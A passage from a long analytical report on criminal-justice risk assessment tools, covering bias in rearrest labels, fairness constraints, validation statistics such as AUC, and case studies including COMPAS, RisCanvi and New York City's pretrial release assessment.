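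Mayson's argument would apply even if police recorded every offence. Poverty or segregation may lead to real differences in offending, and a perfect label would reproduce them. But label quality still affects how much inequality a tool projects. In the earlier example, groups A and B behaved the same way, so a perfect label would have removed the apparent difference between them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that better labels and sensible thresholds matter more than equal error rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. The following example, with accurate scores, shows why they distrust error rates:

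| | People with a 50% risk | People with a 10% risk | False positive rate if the court flags the 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 500 | 500 | 250 of 700 (35.7%) |
| Group D | 200 | 800 | 100 of 820 (12.2%) |

The court treats people with the same risk in the same way, yet group C's false positive rate is almost three times group D's because more of C's members are near the top of the risk scale. To equalise the rates without releasing anyone in C, the court would have to flag about 214 people in D whose risk is only 10 percent, with no clear benefit to anyone.

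This is a strong argument against using error rates to define fairness, but it depends on the scores accurately predicting offending. If heavier policing inflated the scores in group C, applying the same cut-off to everyone would hold its members to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat such label bias as a serious problem, so their position depends on finding a better label. Violent arrests are the obvious candidate, but they too vary greatly between places.

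### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A *fairness constraint* is a rule a model must satisfy, such as flagging equal shares of two groups. Critics argue that such constraints reduce accuracy and lead courts to release more dangerous people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these critics measure accuracy against rearrest. If rearrest is racially biased, a constraint can make a model worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime.

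Groups A and B show how this could work. Suppose a court has room to detain 400 people, and it detains the 400 flagged people in B because they have the highest rearrest rate. Of these, 300 would have reoffended, and police would have arrested 225 of them. Under a fairness constraint, the court detains 200 flagged people from each group. Again, 300 would have reoffended, but police would have arrested only about 188 of them. The constraint therefore lowers accuracy in predicting arrests without changing accuracy in predicting crime.

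A difference in behaviour could also produce the same records. Suppose police catch three quarters of reoffenders in both groups, and that 75 percent of flagged people in B reoffend, compared with 50 percent in A. The shares of flagged people with a new arrest are again 56.25 and 37.5 percent. Detaining 200 flagged people from each group would now include 250 who would reoffend, 50 fewer than detaining 400 from B. Whether the constraint reduces the number of reoffenders detained therefore depends on whether policing or behaviour produced the difference in arrests.

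Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tested constraints on the COMPAS data, after correcting the sampling error. One constraint required equal shares of Black people and others to be flagged, and another aimed for equal error rates. They compared each constrained model with an unconstrained one on 1,244 people, of whom 441 had reoffended according to the records. The counts they report work out as follows:

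| Model | Black people flagged, of 621 | Others flagged, of 623 | Recorded reoffenders flagged, of 441 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison: no constraint | 218 | 82 | 210 | 74.2% |
| First comparison: equal shares flagged | 14 | 9 | 20 | 65.9% |
| Second comparison: no constraint | 296 | 135 | 290 | 76.5% |
| Second comparison: equal error rates | 156 | 63 | 180 | 75.9% |

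The model with equal shares achieves parity by flagging almost nobody. Labelling all 1,244 people low risk would be right 64.5 percent of the time, and the model is hardly better than that. Releasing nearly everyone may be reasonable, but a court could do that without a model.

The second constraint supports their argument better. Overall accuracy hardly changes, even when measured against recorded recidivism. The constrained model wrongly flags 39 people instead of 141, but it also misses 110 more of the recorded reoffenders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not. The constraint also only partly achieves its aim, since the model still misses 51 percent of Black reoffenders and 72 percent of others.

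Neither test measures how accurately a tool predicts true offending, because the data don't record it. The claim that a constraint can make predictions of real risk more accurate is therefore inferred from the bias in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but they argue that it does not reduce safety if the correction is no larger than the racial bias in the arrest data.

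They also have an argument that doesn't depend on biased labels. For most prediction problems, several models are about equally accurate, and some of them produce smaller racial disparities than others. A developer who searches for these may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. The search can't remove the conflict that Chouldechova proved, but few developers will know how close they are to the limit it imposes unless they look.

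### Do the groups offend at different rates?

To show that a constraint would not overcorrect, one needs to know how much of the racial difference in arrests reflects differences in behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that, to their knowledge, no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They also say there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, and if so, the data can't show that the rates are equal either.

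Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests exaggerate Black offending. This has good support for drug offences, since surveys of drug use and sales show nothing like the racial gap in arrests. It has less support for violence, because victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial mix of arrests. As evidence, they cite national figures in which Black people made up 39 percent of those convicted of violent felonies in state courts in 2006, about three times their share of the population. But if offending rates were equal, convictions would have to be extremely biased to produce that gap.

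They also cite research that found no higher rate of violence among Black people after controlling for poverty, neighbourhood crime and policing. This is important evidence against the idea that race itself causes violence. But if a tool doesn't include those conditions, any difference in violence they produce will remain in its data. Two groups can have different rates of violence entirely because one is poorer, and a constraint that assumes equal rates would then overcorrect.

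In New York, police stops of Black people led to arrests less often than stops of White people, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds. This evidence about police behavior is a reason to distrust arrest records, but it doesn't show how often each group offends.

Their estimate of bias has a similar limitation. They find that Black people's COMPAS scores are 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people. They consider this close to the 11 percent racial gap in pretrial detention that another study found, and take the similarity as a strong indication that biased arrests explain the scores. But neither figure compares arrests with offending. And although they say they controlled for criminal history, the variables listed in their appendix include no record of past arrests or convictions, so part of the gap in scores may reflect differences in those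 records.

Evidence about violence in the general population can't establish that the 51 and 39 percent in Broward County reflect a real difference in reoffending, because COMPAS assesses only people who have already entered the justice system. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, the Black defendants in the data may include more people who are unlikely to offend. Their reoffending rate could then be lower than that of White defendants, even if Black people in the general population offended at a higher rate than White people.

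The case for a fairness constraint is strongest when a tool predicts arrest for any offense and drug arrests make up much of the total. It is weaker when a tool predicts only serious violence, because there is better evidence of a real difference between groups and missing a reoffender does more harm.

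## What does it mean to validate a tool against rearrest?

To *validate* a risk tool, researchers compare people's scores with their later police and court records. A successful study establishes that, in one place and over one period, people with higher scores had the recorded outcome more often. If that outcome is rearrest, the study doesn't establish that the scores predict offending.

### What a validation study does

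For the Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), researchers took the PSA scores from felony and misdemeanor arrests in one Illinois county between January 2016 and January 2020. They compared the scores with later missed hearings and new criminal activity among the people whom courts released. A similar study by Policy Research in Pennington County, South Dakota, used 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021. The usual steps are:

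1. Collect past cases in which the tool scored someone and the court then released them.
2. Check the records for missed hearings and new arrests before each case ended.
3. Calculate the failure rate at each score, and the AUC.
4. Repeat the calculations for separate groups, such as Black and White defendants.

The Center for Effective Public Policy's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020) calls the PSA a valid predictor because success rates fell as scores rose in the places that tested it. A tool can meet this low standard while giving a judge little information. For example, it would pass if the share of people with a new arrest rose steadily from 10 percent at the lowest score to 15 percent at the highest.

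California law sets a harder test by requiring validation to measure how accurately a tool assesses the risk to public safety from "the commission of a new criminal offense" (quoted in Sonoma County, 2023). No county records every offence, so researchers have to substitute something the county does record.

Even those records are often poor. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Over Imitation*, cite a 2009 survey in which only 37 percent of pretrial programmes could calculate a rearrest rate. Some programmes report the share of hearings missed, and others report the share of defendants who missed a hearing. If 100 defendants have four hearings each and 20 of them miss one, the first method gives 5 percent and the second gives 20 percent. Bechtel and colleagues also found almost no research on whether two officers who score the same defendant before trial get the same result.

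A validation result from one period may not hold in the next. In the Catalan data that Singh and Castillo assembled, 44 percent of people who left prison between 2010 and 2014 were recidivists, compared with 29 percent of those who left in 2019. A tool whose average prediction matched the first group's rate would overestimate the second group's rate by about half.

### How accurate are the tools?

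*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021) reviewed research available by December 2018. It covered 11 studies of six pretrial tools and reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A later study of the PSA by Severson and Ferguson, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, covered 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. The PSA's violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, had higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.79, in the National Institute of Justice's 2021 revalidation.

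*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest review for sentencing. It covers 36 studies of nine tools, with 597,665 participants in seven countries. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. They tended to be higher in smaller studies and in studies by a tool's own developers. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 at high risk of bias, often because researchers could not track new offences by people who had moved to another state. They found no eligible study of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia's judges use.

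Researchers often label these numbers. According to the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is rated "good" on a common scale, and 0.71 or higher is "excellent". Ignoring ties, a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks 29 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such labels because researchers use different cutoffs and because the AUC a court needs depends on how it uses the score.

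Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, which the AUC does not measure. Both evaluated Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a predicted risk of 19 percent corresponded to an actual rate of about 10 percent. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the sample was too small to rule out perfect calibration.

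*Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* describes an example of better reporting. The developers of OxRec, a tool for released prisoners, published its formula and tested its calibration in Sweden and the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues also praise OxRec, which had an AUC of 0.76 in an external test, but Fazel helped develop it, so their own warning about developers' studies applies.

The AUCs in these reviews measure different things. The review of sentencing tools includes seven studies of the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire about criminal history and personal circumstances. Some tested it against rearrest, others against reconviction or a return to prison, and the follow-up ranged from one to five years. Two studies that both report an AUC of 0.65 may therefore support different claims.

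### What a high AUC can hide

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should agree with other good measures of depression, such as a clinician's diagnosis (*convergent validity*), and should not mainly measure something else, such as anxiety (*discriminant validity*).

Researchers can test a risk tool's convergent validity by comparing its scores with several measures of offending. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, recommend adding convictions, filed charges and self-reports to rearrest, because official records may be biased. Self-reports would add the most, because people can report crimes that the police never discovered, although some will hide them.

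Comparing a tool's scores with arrests alone is not enough to validate it, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people, each with a 40 percent chance of offending. Half live in an area where police catch three quarters of offenders, and the other half live where police catch one in 20. A tool gives a high score to everyone in the first area and a low score to everyone in the second.

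| | People | Offenders | People with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 | 150 |
| Low score | 500 | 200 | 10 |

The tool's AUC for predicting arrests is 0.76, which is "excellent" on the common scale. It is also perfectly calibrated if it predicts a 30 percent chance of arrest for the first group and 2 percent for the second. But its AUC for predicting offending is 0.5, the same as guessing, because its predictions reflect only where the police are.

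Errors in the label can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose another tool flags all 400 offenders and nobody else, and police catch 30 percent of offenders regardless of where they live. Judged by arrest records, 120 of the flags are correct and 280 look like mistakes, so this perfect tool has an AUC of only 0.84. An AUC measured against rearrest is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well a tool predicts offending.

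### Does COMPAS predict more than youth?

Even without a record of true offending, researchers can check whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) develops a test for this and applies it to COMPAS. Because earlier research had found that recidivism models rely heavily on age and past offences, Coston asked whether the COMPAS score predicts rearrest within two years better than it predicts that someone is under 25. A tool may use age as an input, but its score should contain information about risk beyond the person's age.

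The test converts each COMPAS score into two probabilities, one of rearrest and one of being under 25, using a separate set of cases to fit each conversion. It then measures how far each probability was from the truth for every person. The tool passes if the errors for age tend to be larger than the errors for rearrest by more than chance would explain.

COMPAS did not pass either of two tests, each of which required a p-value below about 0.025 because there were two. Coston first tested whether the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts youth, and the p-value was close to 1. The second test was whether the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts that a defendant is Black, and the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit. Coston stresses that such a failure is inconclusive, because the design limits the chance of passing a bad tool but not the chance of failing a good one.

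The result for age may be due in large part to how few defendants are under 25. In the original Broward County data, about a fifth were under 25, and 45 percent had a new arrest. If a score contained no information, the best conversion would give everyone a 20 percent chance of being under 25 and a 45 percent chance of rearrest. The average squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for age and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25 for rearrest, so even a useless score would seem to predict youth better than rearrest. Coston converts the scores separately to remove the influence of base rates, but the rarer outcome still has an advantage.

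The AUC does not have this problem, but it also raises concern. For COMPAS, Coston reports an AUC of 0.702 for rearrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black. The score therefore separates people by youth almost as well as by rearrest, the outcome it is meant to predict. This could happen if young people do reoffend more, so it doesn't prove that COMPAS measures only youth. Even if the score predicted rearrest much better than it predicted age or race, that wouldn't prove that it measures offending, because rearrest could still be a poor proxy for offending.

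### Equally accurate models can disagree

A validation study measures a tool's average performance, but another tool with the same performance might give a particular person a different score. Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens using the data behind RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons. The outcome they predicted was a return to prison, so the problem is not limited to rearrest.

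Singh and Castillo used a computer to search for simple points systems based on RisCanvi's 43 inputs. It found 78 with similar error rates and similar gaps in error between groups. Some systems gave a lot of weight to inputs that had almost none in others. The researchers then compared the systems' predictions for 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

Two systems picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91 percent of the time. For nearly 70 percent of people, all 78 systems made the same prediction. For the remaining 30 percent or so, more than 500 people, whether they were predicted to be recidivists depended on the system. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

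Singh and Castillo consider this level of arbitrariness limited because it could have been much worse. Two models that are each wrong about roughly 30 percent of people never disagree if they are wrong about the same people, but disagree about roughly 60 percent of people if their errors do not overlap. In Catalonia, the errors mostly overlapped. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest their figure may be lower partly because they required every system to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's predicted risk for making progress in rehabilitation.

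Even limited disagreement among the 78 systems matters for someone near the cut-off. We cannot tell from the validation figures which system is right about that person, and the choice among them may depend on little more than where the computer began its search. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the systems produces. Compared with a typical single model, this reduced the false positive rate from 43 to 28 percent but raised the share of recidivists missed from 17 to 31 percent.

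The study also shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. The version of RisCanvi in use correctly classified 71.5 percent of the people released in 2019, but it missed 84 percent of the recidivists. A rule that predicted no recidivism for anyone would have been correct for about 71 percent of the people released.

### Why most flags for rare violence are wrong

Judges may care most about violence, but few released defendants are arrested for it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the usual rate of pretrial arrest for a violent felony at 2 to 5 percent, and shows how hard this makes it for a "high risk" flag to be right.

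Let *p* be the base rate. The tool flags a share *s* of the people who will have the outcome and a share *q* of the people who will not. Among everyone, the correct flags are *s* × *p* and the false ones are *q* × (1 − *p*). For a flag to be right with probability of at least *a*, the correct flags must make up at least that share of the total:

*sp* ≥ *a* × [*sp* + *q*(1 − *p*)]

Moving the *sp* terms to one side gives *sp*(1 − *a*) ≥ *aq*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *q*, *p* and (1 − *a*) gives the bound:

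*s* / *q* ≥ [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The left-hand side, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times as common the flag is among people with the outcome as among people without it. If *p* is 3 percent and *a* is 50 percent, the ratio must be at least 1 × 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. Among 10,000 defendants, 300 would be arrested for a violent offense. To reach that ratio, a tool that flags 180 of them can flag no more than 180 of the other 9,700.

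| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% of flags to be right | Ratio needed for 50% | Flags that are right if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 31% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 17% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 11% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 8% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 4% |

Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6 at the cut-offs in use. The only ratio calculated directly from individual records is for COMPAS in Broward County. COMPAS flagged 39.6 percent of the people who had a new violent arrest and 9.2 percent of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. About 47 percent of the people it flagged had a new violent arrest, but only because the study defined violence broadly enough that 17.3 percent of everyone in it had one. The rest of the estimate relies mainly on published AUCs, which do not determine the ratio at a particular cut-off.

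If COMPAS had the same ratio where the base rate was 3 percent, it would flag about 1,011 of 10,000 people. Of those flagged, 119, or 12 percent, would have a violent arrest, compared with 2 percent of the people it did not flag. Flagged people would be almost six times as likely as the rest to be arrested for violence, but 88 percent of them would not be. Pollanen expresses this as the *number needed to detain*. A court would have to jail between eight and nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it.

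Recalibrating the scores would not improve the ratio of true to false positives. If a tool changes the probability attached to a score of 8 from 40 percent to 12 percent, the estimate becomes more accurate, but the same people are still above the cut-off. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but the tool then misses more of the people who will be violent.

The bound follows from arithmetic, but the ratio it requires depends on the base rate. Judges may have detained the most dangerous defendants, so the rate among all defendants could be higher than the rate among those released. Pollanen calculates that if the rate were 6 percent rather than 3, the required ratio would still be about 16. The rate of offending may also be higher than the rate of rearrest, because some crimes go unsolved. If police catch 30 percent of violent offenders, a rearrest rate of 3 percent means that 10 percent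 of people offended, and the required ratio falls to 9. That is closer to the ratios tools achieve for arrest, but their ratio for offending is unknown.

The 50 percent target is also a choice. Pollanen uses it because "more likely than not" is a familiar legal standard, without suggesting that the law requires it. US federal law requires clear and convincing evidence before a court detains someone as dangerous, a standard that judges in one survey put at about 75 percent. Someone can accept all of the arithmetic and still think a 12 percent chance of serious violence is enough to justify jail, but they should be willing to state that view openly.

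### The effect of surveillance

Pollanen adds that heavy policing can make flags less reliable even when two groups are equally violent. Many tools count markers in a person's record, such as past arrests and pending charges. If police watch one group more closely, its peaceful members collect more markers, so more of them cross the cut-off and are flagged.

Pollanen's illustration has 10 possible markers, and 3 percent of each group will be violent. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15 percent of records in the less policed group and 35 percent in the more policed group. The tool flags 62.4 percent of violent people in both groups.

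| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful people flagged | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

Pollanen chose these values to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. A ratio of 56.7 is far beyond anything found in practice, so the size of the gap is not a forecast. The argument also assumes that violent people have equally long records in both groups, although heavier policing would probably lengthen theirs too. But with these numbers and the same cut-off, even if the tool flagged every violent person in the more policed group, only 17 percent of its flags there would be right. A higher cut-off for that group might then do better, but it would treat people with identical records differently.

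The Broward County data are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. On average, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. Differences in policing or behaviour could produce this pattern. Because the outcome is itself an arrest, policing may have affected both the recorded risk factors and the false positive rates.

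### Are judges any better?

Desmarais and colleagues argue that critics hold tools to the wrong standard. They think a tool should be assessed by whether it improves on a judge's unaided judgment, which is often formed within a few minutes. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than human ones, and point out that judges' errors include racial bias. They add that validation studies have shown how rarely released defendants are arrested for violence, typically 1 to 3 percent of the time, a finding defence lawyers can use to argue for release.

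A county deciding whether to adopt a tool is right to compare it with judges, but the bound on rare violence applies to any way of choosing whom to flag, including a judge's. For an outcome with a 3 percent base rate, judges who want to be right about half the people they flag also need a likelihood ratio of 32, and nobody has shown that judges achieve it.

An ordinary validation study cannot show that a tool beats a judge, because it contains no predictions by judges. An AUC of 0.70 might be better or worse than what judges in the same county would have achieved. Laboratory experiments do compare people with algorithms on the same cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people without legal training sometimes matched the algorithm when they learned after each case whether they had been right, but did considerably worse without that feedback. The participants saw only a few relevant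 facts, while a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, arguments and the defendant's manner in court.

The New York simulation supports the defenders, but it tested a purpose-built model rather than a tool courts were using. The randomised trial of the PSA is more relevant to the choice a county faces because it took place in a real court, and it found no significant difference in errors.

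A tool trained on arrests has an advantage over a judge if researchers score both on arrests. Suppose the judge correctly recognises that someone from a heavily policed area is no more likely to offend than anyone else, but the tool gives that person a high risk score. If police then arrest the person for something they would have missed elsewhere, researchers will count the judge's assessment as wrong and the tool's as right.

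Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies more when the outcomes they measure depend less on the police, such as missed hearings and breaches of parole conditions. Missed hearings are the better choice because recorded breaches also depend on how closely people are supervised. The New York comparison mainly used missed hearings, so it is less vulnerable to biased arrests. However, it is also less informative about violence, because courts have no comparable record of violence that is independent of the police.

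## Can a tool's objective be corrected, and who should set it?

Developers can change the outcome a tool predicts, the facts it uses and the way it reports the result. Each change addresses one kind of error, and most have drawbacks. Several also require officials to decide publicly what a vendor would otherwise decide privately, such as how much worse an assault is than a missed hearing.

### Predicting something else

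Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest training tools on serious offences instead of minor ones, or on convictions instead of arrests, to reduce the influence of officers' discretion. *Requirement 1*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and campaign groups, gives bank robbery and marijuana possession as two extremes. Banks probably report nearly every robbery, and police have good reason to record it. Black and White Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black Americans for possessing it much more often.

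A narrower label gives a model fewer examples of the outcome to learn from. Suppose police rearrest 20 percent of released defendants for any offence but only 3 percent for a violent one. Then 10,000 past cases would contain 2,000 rearrests but only 300 violent ones, and a developer would need about 67,000 cases to find 2,000 violent rearrests. Pooling data from many counties provides more cases, but police in some counties solve far more of their violent crimes than police in others. Serious violence is also rare however it is labelled, so most high-risk flags for it would still be wrong.

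Convictions exclude some false arrests, but they depend on prosecutors and take longer to collect. The developers of a pretrial tool would have to wait for the new case to finish as well as the original one.

Predicting missed court dates removes most of the police's influence on the label, because the court records who came. But the score doesn't measure the risk of violence. It also doesn't distinguish flight from ordinary absences, which the Partnership on AI warns could unfairly put people with dependants or poor transport in jail. Toolmakers lack consistent data on why people miss court, so the Partnership suggests that policymakers define the reasons and start collecting data on them. A court could begin by recording whether people who miss a date return voluntarily within a month.

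### Removing inputs that track policing

Leaving out an input such as neighbourhood can improve predictions of offending if the input mainly reflects where the police are, but arrest data can't show whether it does. If the input also reflects real differences in behaviour, leaving it out makes the tool less accurate.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) lists a few cases in which public criticism led to a repair. In one, a British police force changed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

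New York's legislature made a similar change by ordering the expungement of records in which the only convictions were for two marijuana charges. New York City's release tool therefore ignores those convictions and any related warrants. According to *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, this affected fewer than 1 percent of recommendations and could only make them more lenient. The effect was small partly because the tool still counts other convictions, other warrants and pending cases, which also depend partly on the police. Removing an input also doesn't change the label, so a tool that ignores marijuana convictions but still predicts marijuana arrests would keep much of the same bias.

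### Better evidence about offending

The Partnership on AI proposes correcting arrest or conviction data with surveys, such as the national victimization survey and the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. In the youth surveys, people report their own offences and arrests.

Suppose police record 200 arrests in each of two groups, and surveys suggest that one in 10 offences leads to an arrest in the first group and one in five in the second. An analyst would count each arrest as 10 offences in the first group and five in the second, which gives totals of 2,000 and 1,000. If the true figure for the first group were one in eight, its total would be 1,600, so an error in the survey also makes the label wrong.

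Reweighting corrects group totals but can't identify which people committed the missing offences. It works only for characteristics the surveys record, such as age, sex and race, and the law may prevent a developer from using race. A county could survey its own released defendants, but they would have little reason to admit to crimes unless the law kept their answers out of court.

The Partnership therefore adds a second condition, a method researchers accept for checking whether the correction worked. It knew of no risk tool built this way, and some of its experts oppose risk tools because they doubt anyone can collect enough data to meet both conditions.

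An easier option is to keep the label and report the results under a range of assumptions about its bias. Suppose person E has a 12 percent chance of arrest and lives where police catch between 30 and 60 percent of people who offend. If police arrest nobody by mistake, E's chance of offending is between 20 and 40 percent. Person F has a 15 percent chance of arrest but lives where police catch between 50 and 75 percent, so F's chance of offending is between 20 and 30 percent. An arrest-based tool ranks F higher, but either could be more likely to offend.

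Such a range prevents a court from relying on a ranking that the data don't support, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide about E and F right away. Someone also has to choose the assumptions, and a vendor would have an incentive to choose ones that produce a narrow range.

### Separate scores and open weights

Giving a separate score for each goal, as the PSA does, stops a high chance of a missed hearing from looking like a high chance of violence. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that when a judge has to consider many other factors, a recommendation can mislead where a narrow prediction would not. But with separate scores, the judge has to combine them, which users may not want to do, and each score still has the errors of its own label. The designers of New York City's tool considered showing judges only a score and a chance of appearance, but most of the people they consulted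 found an explicit recommendation helpful.

If a tool or a local grid combines goals, officials can publish the weights, whether these come from a crime harm index or a vote. Ludwig and Mullainathan say algorithms have "equity knobs", meaning that policymakers can adjust how much priority a tool gives to equality between groups. Narayanan stresses that the choice of setting is a political question, and that advocates often present their answer as a scientific one. Publishing the setting lets opponents challenge it, which will slow adoption and may end it. But publication doesn't improve the data. If the estimated risk of violence is twice as high as it should be, multiplying it by a carefully debated weight of 20 preserves the error.

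### New York City's release tool

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, interviews people under arrest before their first hearing and advises the judge whether to release them on recognizance, meaning without bail, on a promise to return. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) explains that state law makes return to court the purpose of bail and bars judges from setting bail because of a perceived danger to the public. The agency's tool therefore predicts only whether a person will attend every hearing.

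In November 2019 a new version replaced one from 2003. The research firm Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab, under Jens Ludwig, led the work. They tested about 2,000 possible inputs and kept eight. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for recent warrants, convictions, a pending case, an unstable address or having no phone. Someone who loses 5 points for having no address, 3 for having no phone and 3 for a pending case scores 14. The tool recommends release for that person on a misdemeanor charge, but on a felony charge it recommends that the judge "consider all options".

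Ludwig and Mullainathan present the tool as proof of what good design can do. Under the old tool, 32 percent of Black and 41 percent of White defendants received a release recommendation. Under the new one, the figures were 83.9 and 83.5 percent. The last two figures come from Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, which covers the tool's first four months, but the first two come from cases in 2014. The builders' technical report also shows what the new tool would have recommended in the 2014 cases:

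| Share released, or recommended for release, on recognizance | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, 2014 cases | 31.7% | 41.1% | 9.4 |
| New tool, 2014 cases | 86.6% | 90.9% | 4.3 |
| Judges, 2014 cases | 62.7% | 70.3% | 7.6 |
| New tool, November 2019 to March 2020 | 83.9% | 83.5% | −0.4 |
| Judges, November 2019 to March 2020 | 69.4% | 72.0% | 2.6 |

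On the same cases, the new tool only halved the gap. The rest of the fall to zero reflects differences between the people who came before the courts in 2014 and those who did in 2019–2020.

### A new threshold more than a new model

The new model ranks people only slightly better than the old one. Its AUC on the 2014 cases was 0.677, compared with 0.670, so it put about seven more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order. That improvement is too small to explain a rise in release recommendations from 35 to 88 percent. Most of the rise came from the threshold, which the designers set to recommend release for as many people as possible while keeping the expected number of missed hearings among them at or below the number observed in 2014.

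Lowering the bar for release also narrows the racial gap in percentage points almost automatically. If a tool recommended everyone for release, the gap would be zero however poor its model was. The racial difference in odds hardly changed on the 2014 cases. White defendants' odds of a release recommendation were 1.50 times those of Black defendants under the old tool and 1.55 times under the new one. The disparity grew among people not recommended for release. Black defendants were 1.16 times as likely as White defendants to be in that group under the old tool (68.3 against 58.9 percent) and 1.47 times as likely under the new one (13.4 against 9.1 percent). The group is far smaller under the new tool, so many more Black defendants benefit from the change than lose by it, but the benefit came from lowering the bar, a policy choice the city could also have made with the old scores.

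The promise of no additional missed hearings depends on two assumptions. The first is that the estimates for jailed defendants are accurate. About 16 percent of defendants in the 2014 cases stayed in jail until their cases ended, so Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York had to estimate from recorded facts alone how they would have behaved if released. The second is that judges release only the people the tool recommends, because the calculation leaves out missed hearings by anyone else they release.

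The designers could have used one threshold for all charges, but they projected that this would increase missed hearings by 22 percent in nonviolent felony cases and 41 percent in violent felony cases. They therefore set a separate threshold for each type of charge, matching the number of people judges released in 2014. The minimum score for a release recommendation is 12 for a misdemeanor, 16 for a nonviolent felony and 19 for a violent felony. On average, 33 percent of people who score 12 miss a hearing, compared with 18 percent of those who score 19. If needless restrictions do the same harm in both cases, the thresholds imply that a missed hearing in a violent felony case is about 1.8 times as bad as one in a misdemeanor case. Anyone can calculate this weight because the designers published the thresholds and their reasoning, but the weight results from how many people judges released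 in 2014 and was not set directly.

### What happened when judges used it

The people who first reported the tool's success had helped to create it. Ludwig led one of the two teams and co-wrote the article that presents the tool as a model. The article discloses this connection. Peterson was research director at the agency that runs the tool. That agency also conducted the later check of the tool's accuracy, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz's *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025).

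Goh and colleagues, who did not build the tool, report an AUC of 0.796 from this check on cases from 2022 and 2023. Of the released people whom the tool had recommended for release, 90 percent attended every hearing. This is good performance for the field. The tool's AUC was 0.677 on the 2014 cases, and its scoring formula had not changed since then, so the improvement must come from changes in the cases or in how the courts handled and recorded them.

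Goh and colleagues studied 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release for 87 percent of Black, 88 percent of Hispanic and 85 percent of White defendants. They suggest that the tool may avoid the racial gaps found in others because it predicts court attendance, while the others predict rearrest.

Judges' decisions were much less even. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it to 26 percent of Black, 32 percent of Hispanic and 43 percent of White defendants. After adjustment for other recorded differences, such as charges and criminal history, Black defendants were still 9 percentage points less likely than White defendants to receive it. The 2.6-point gap in the early figures covered all charges, and most cases were misdemeanors, in which judges release most people. That gap was smaller than the 7.6 points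 of 2014, but the drop can't be credited to the tool either, because a state law ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies in January 2020. Arnold and colleagues attribute two thirds of the racial gap in the city's release rates before the new tool to judges treating equally risky defendants differently.

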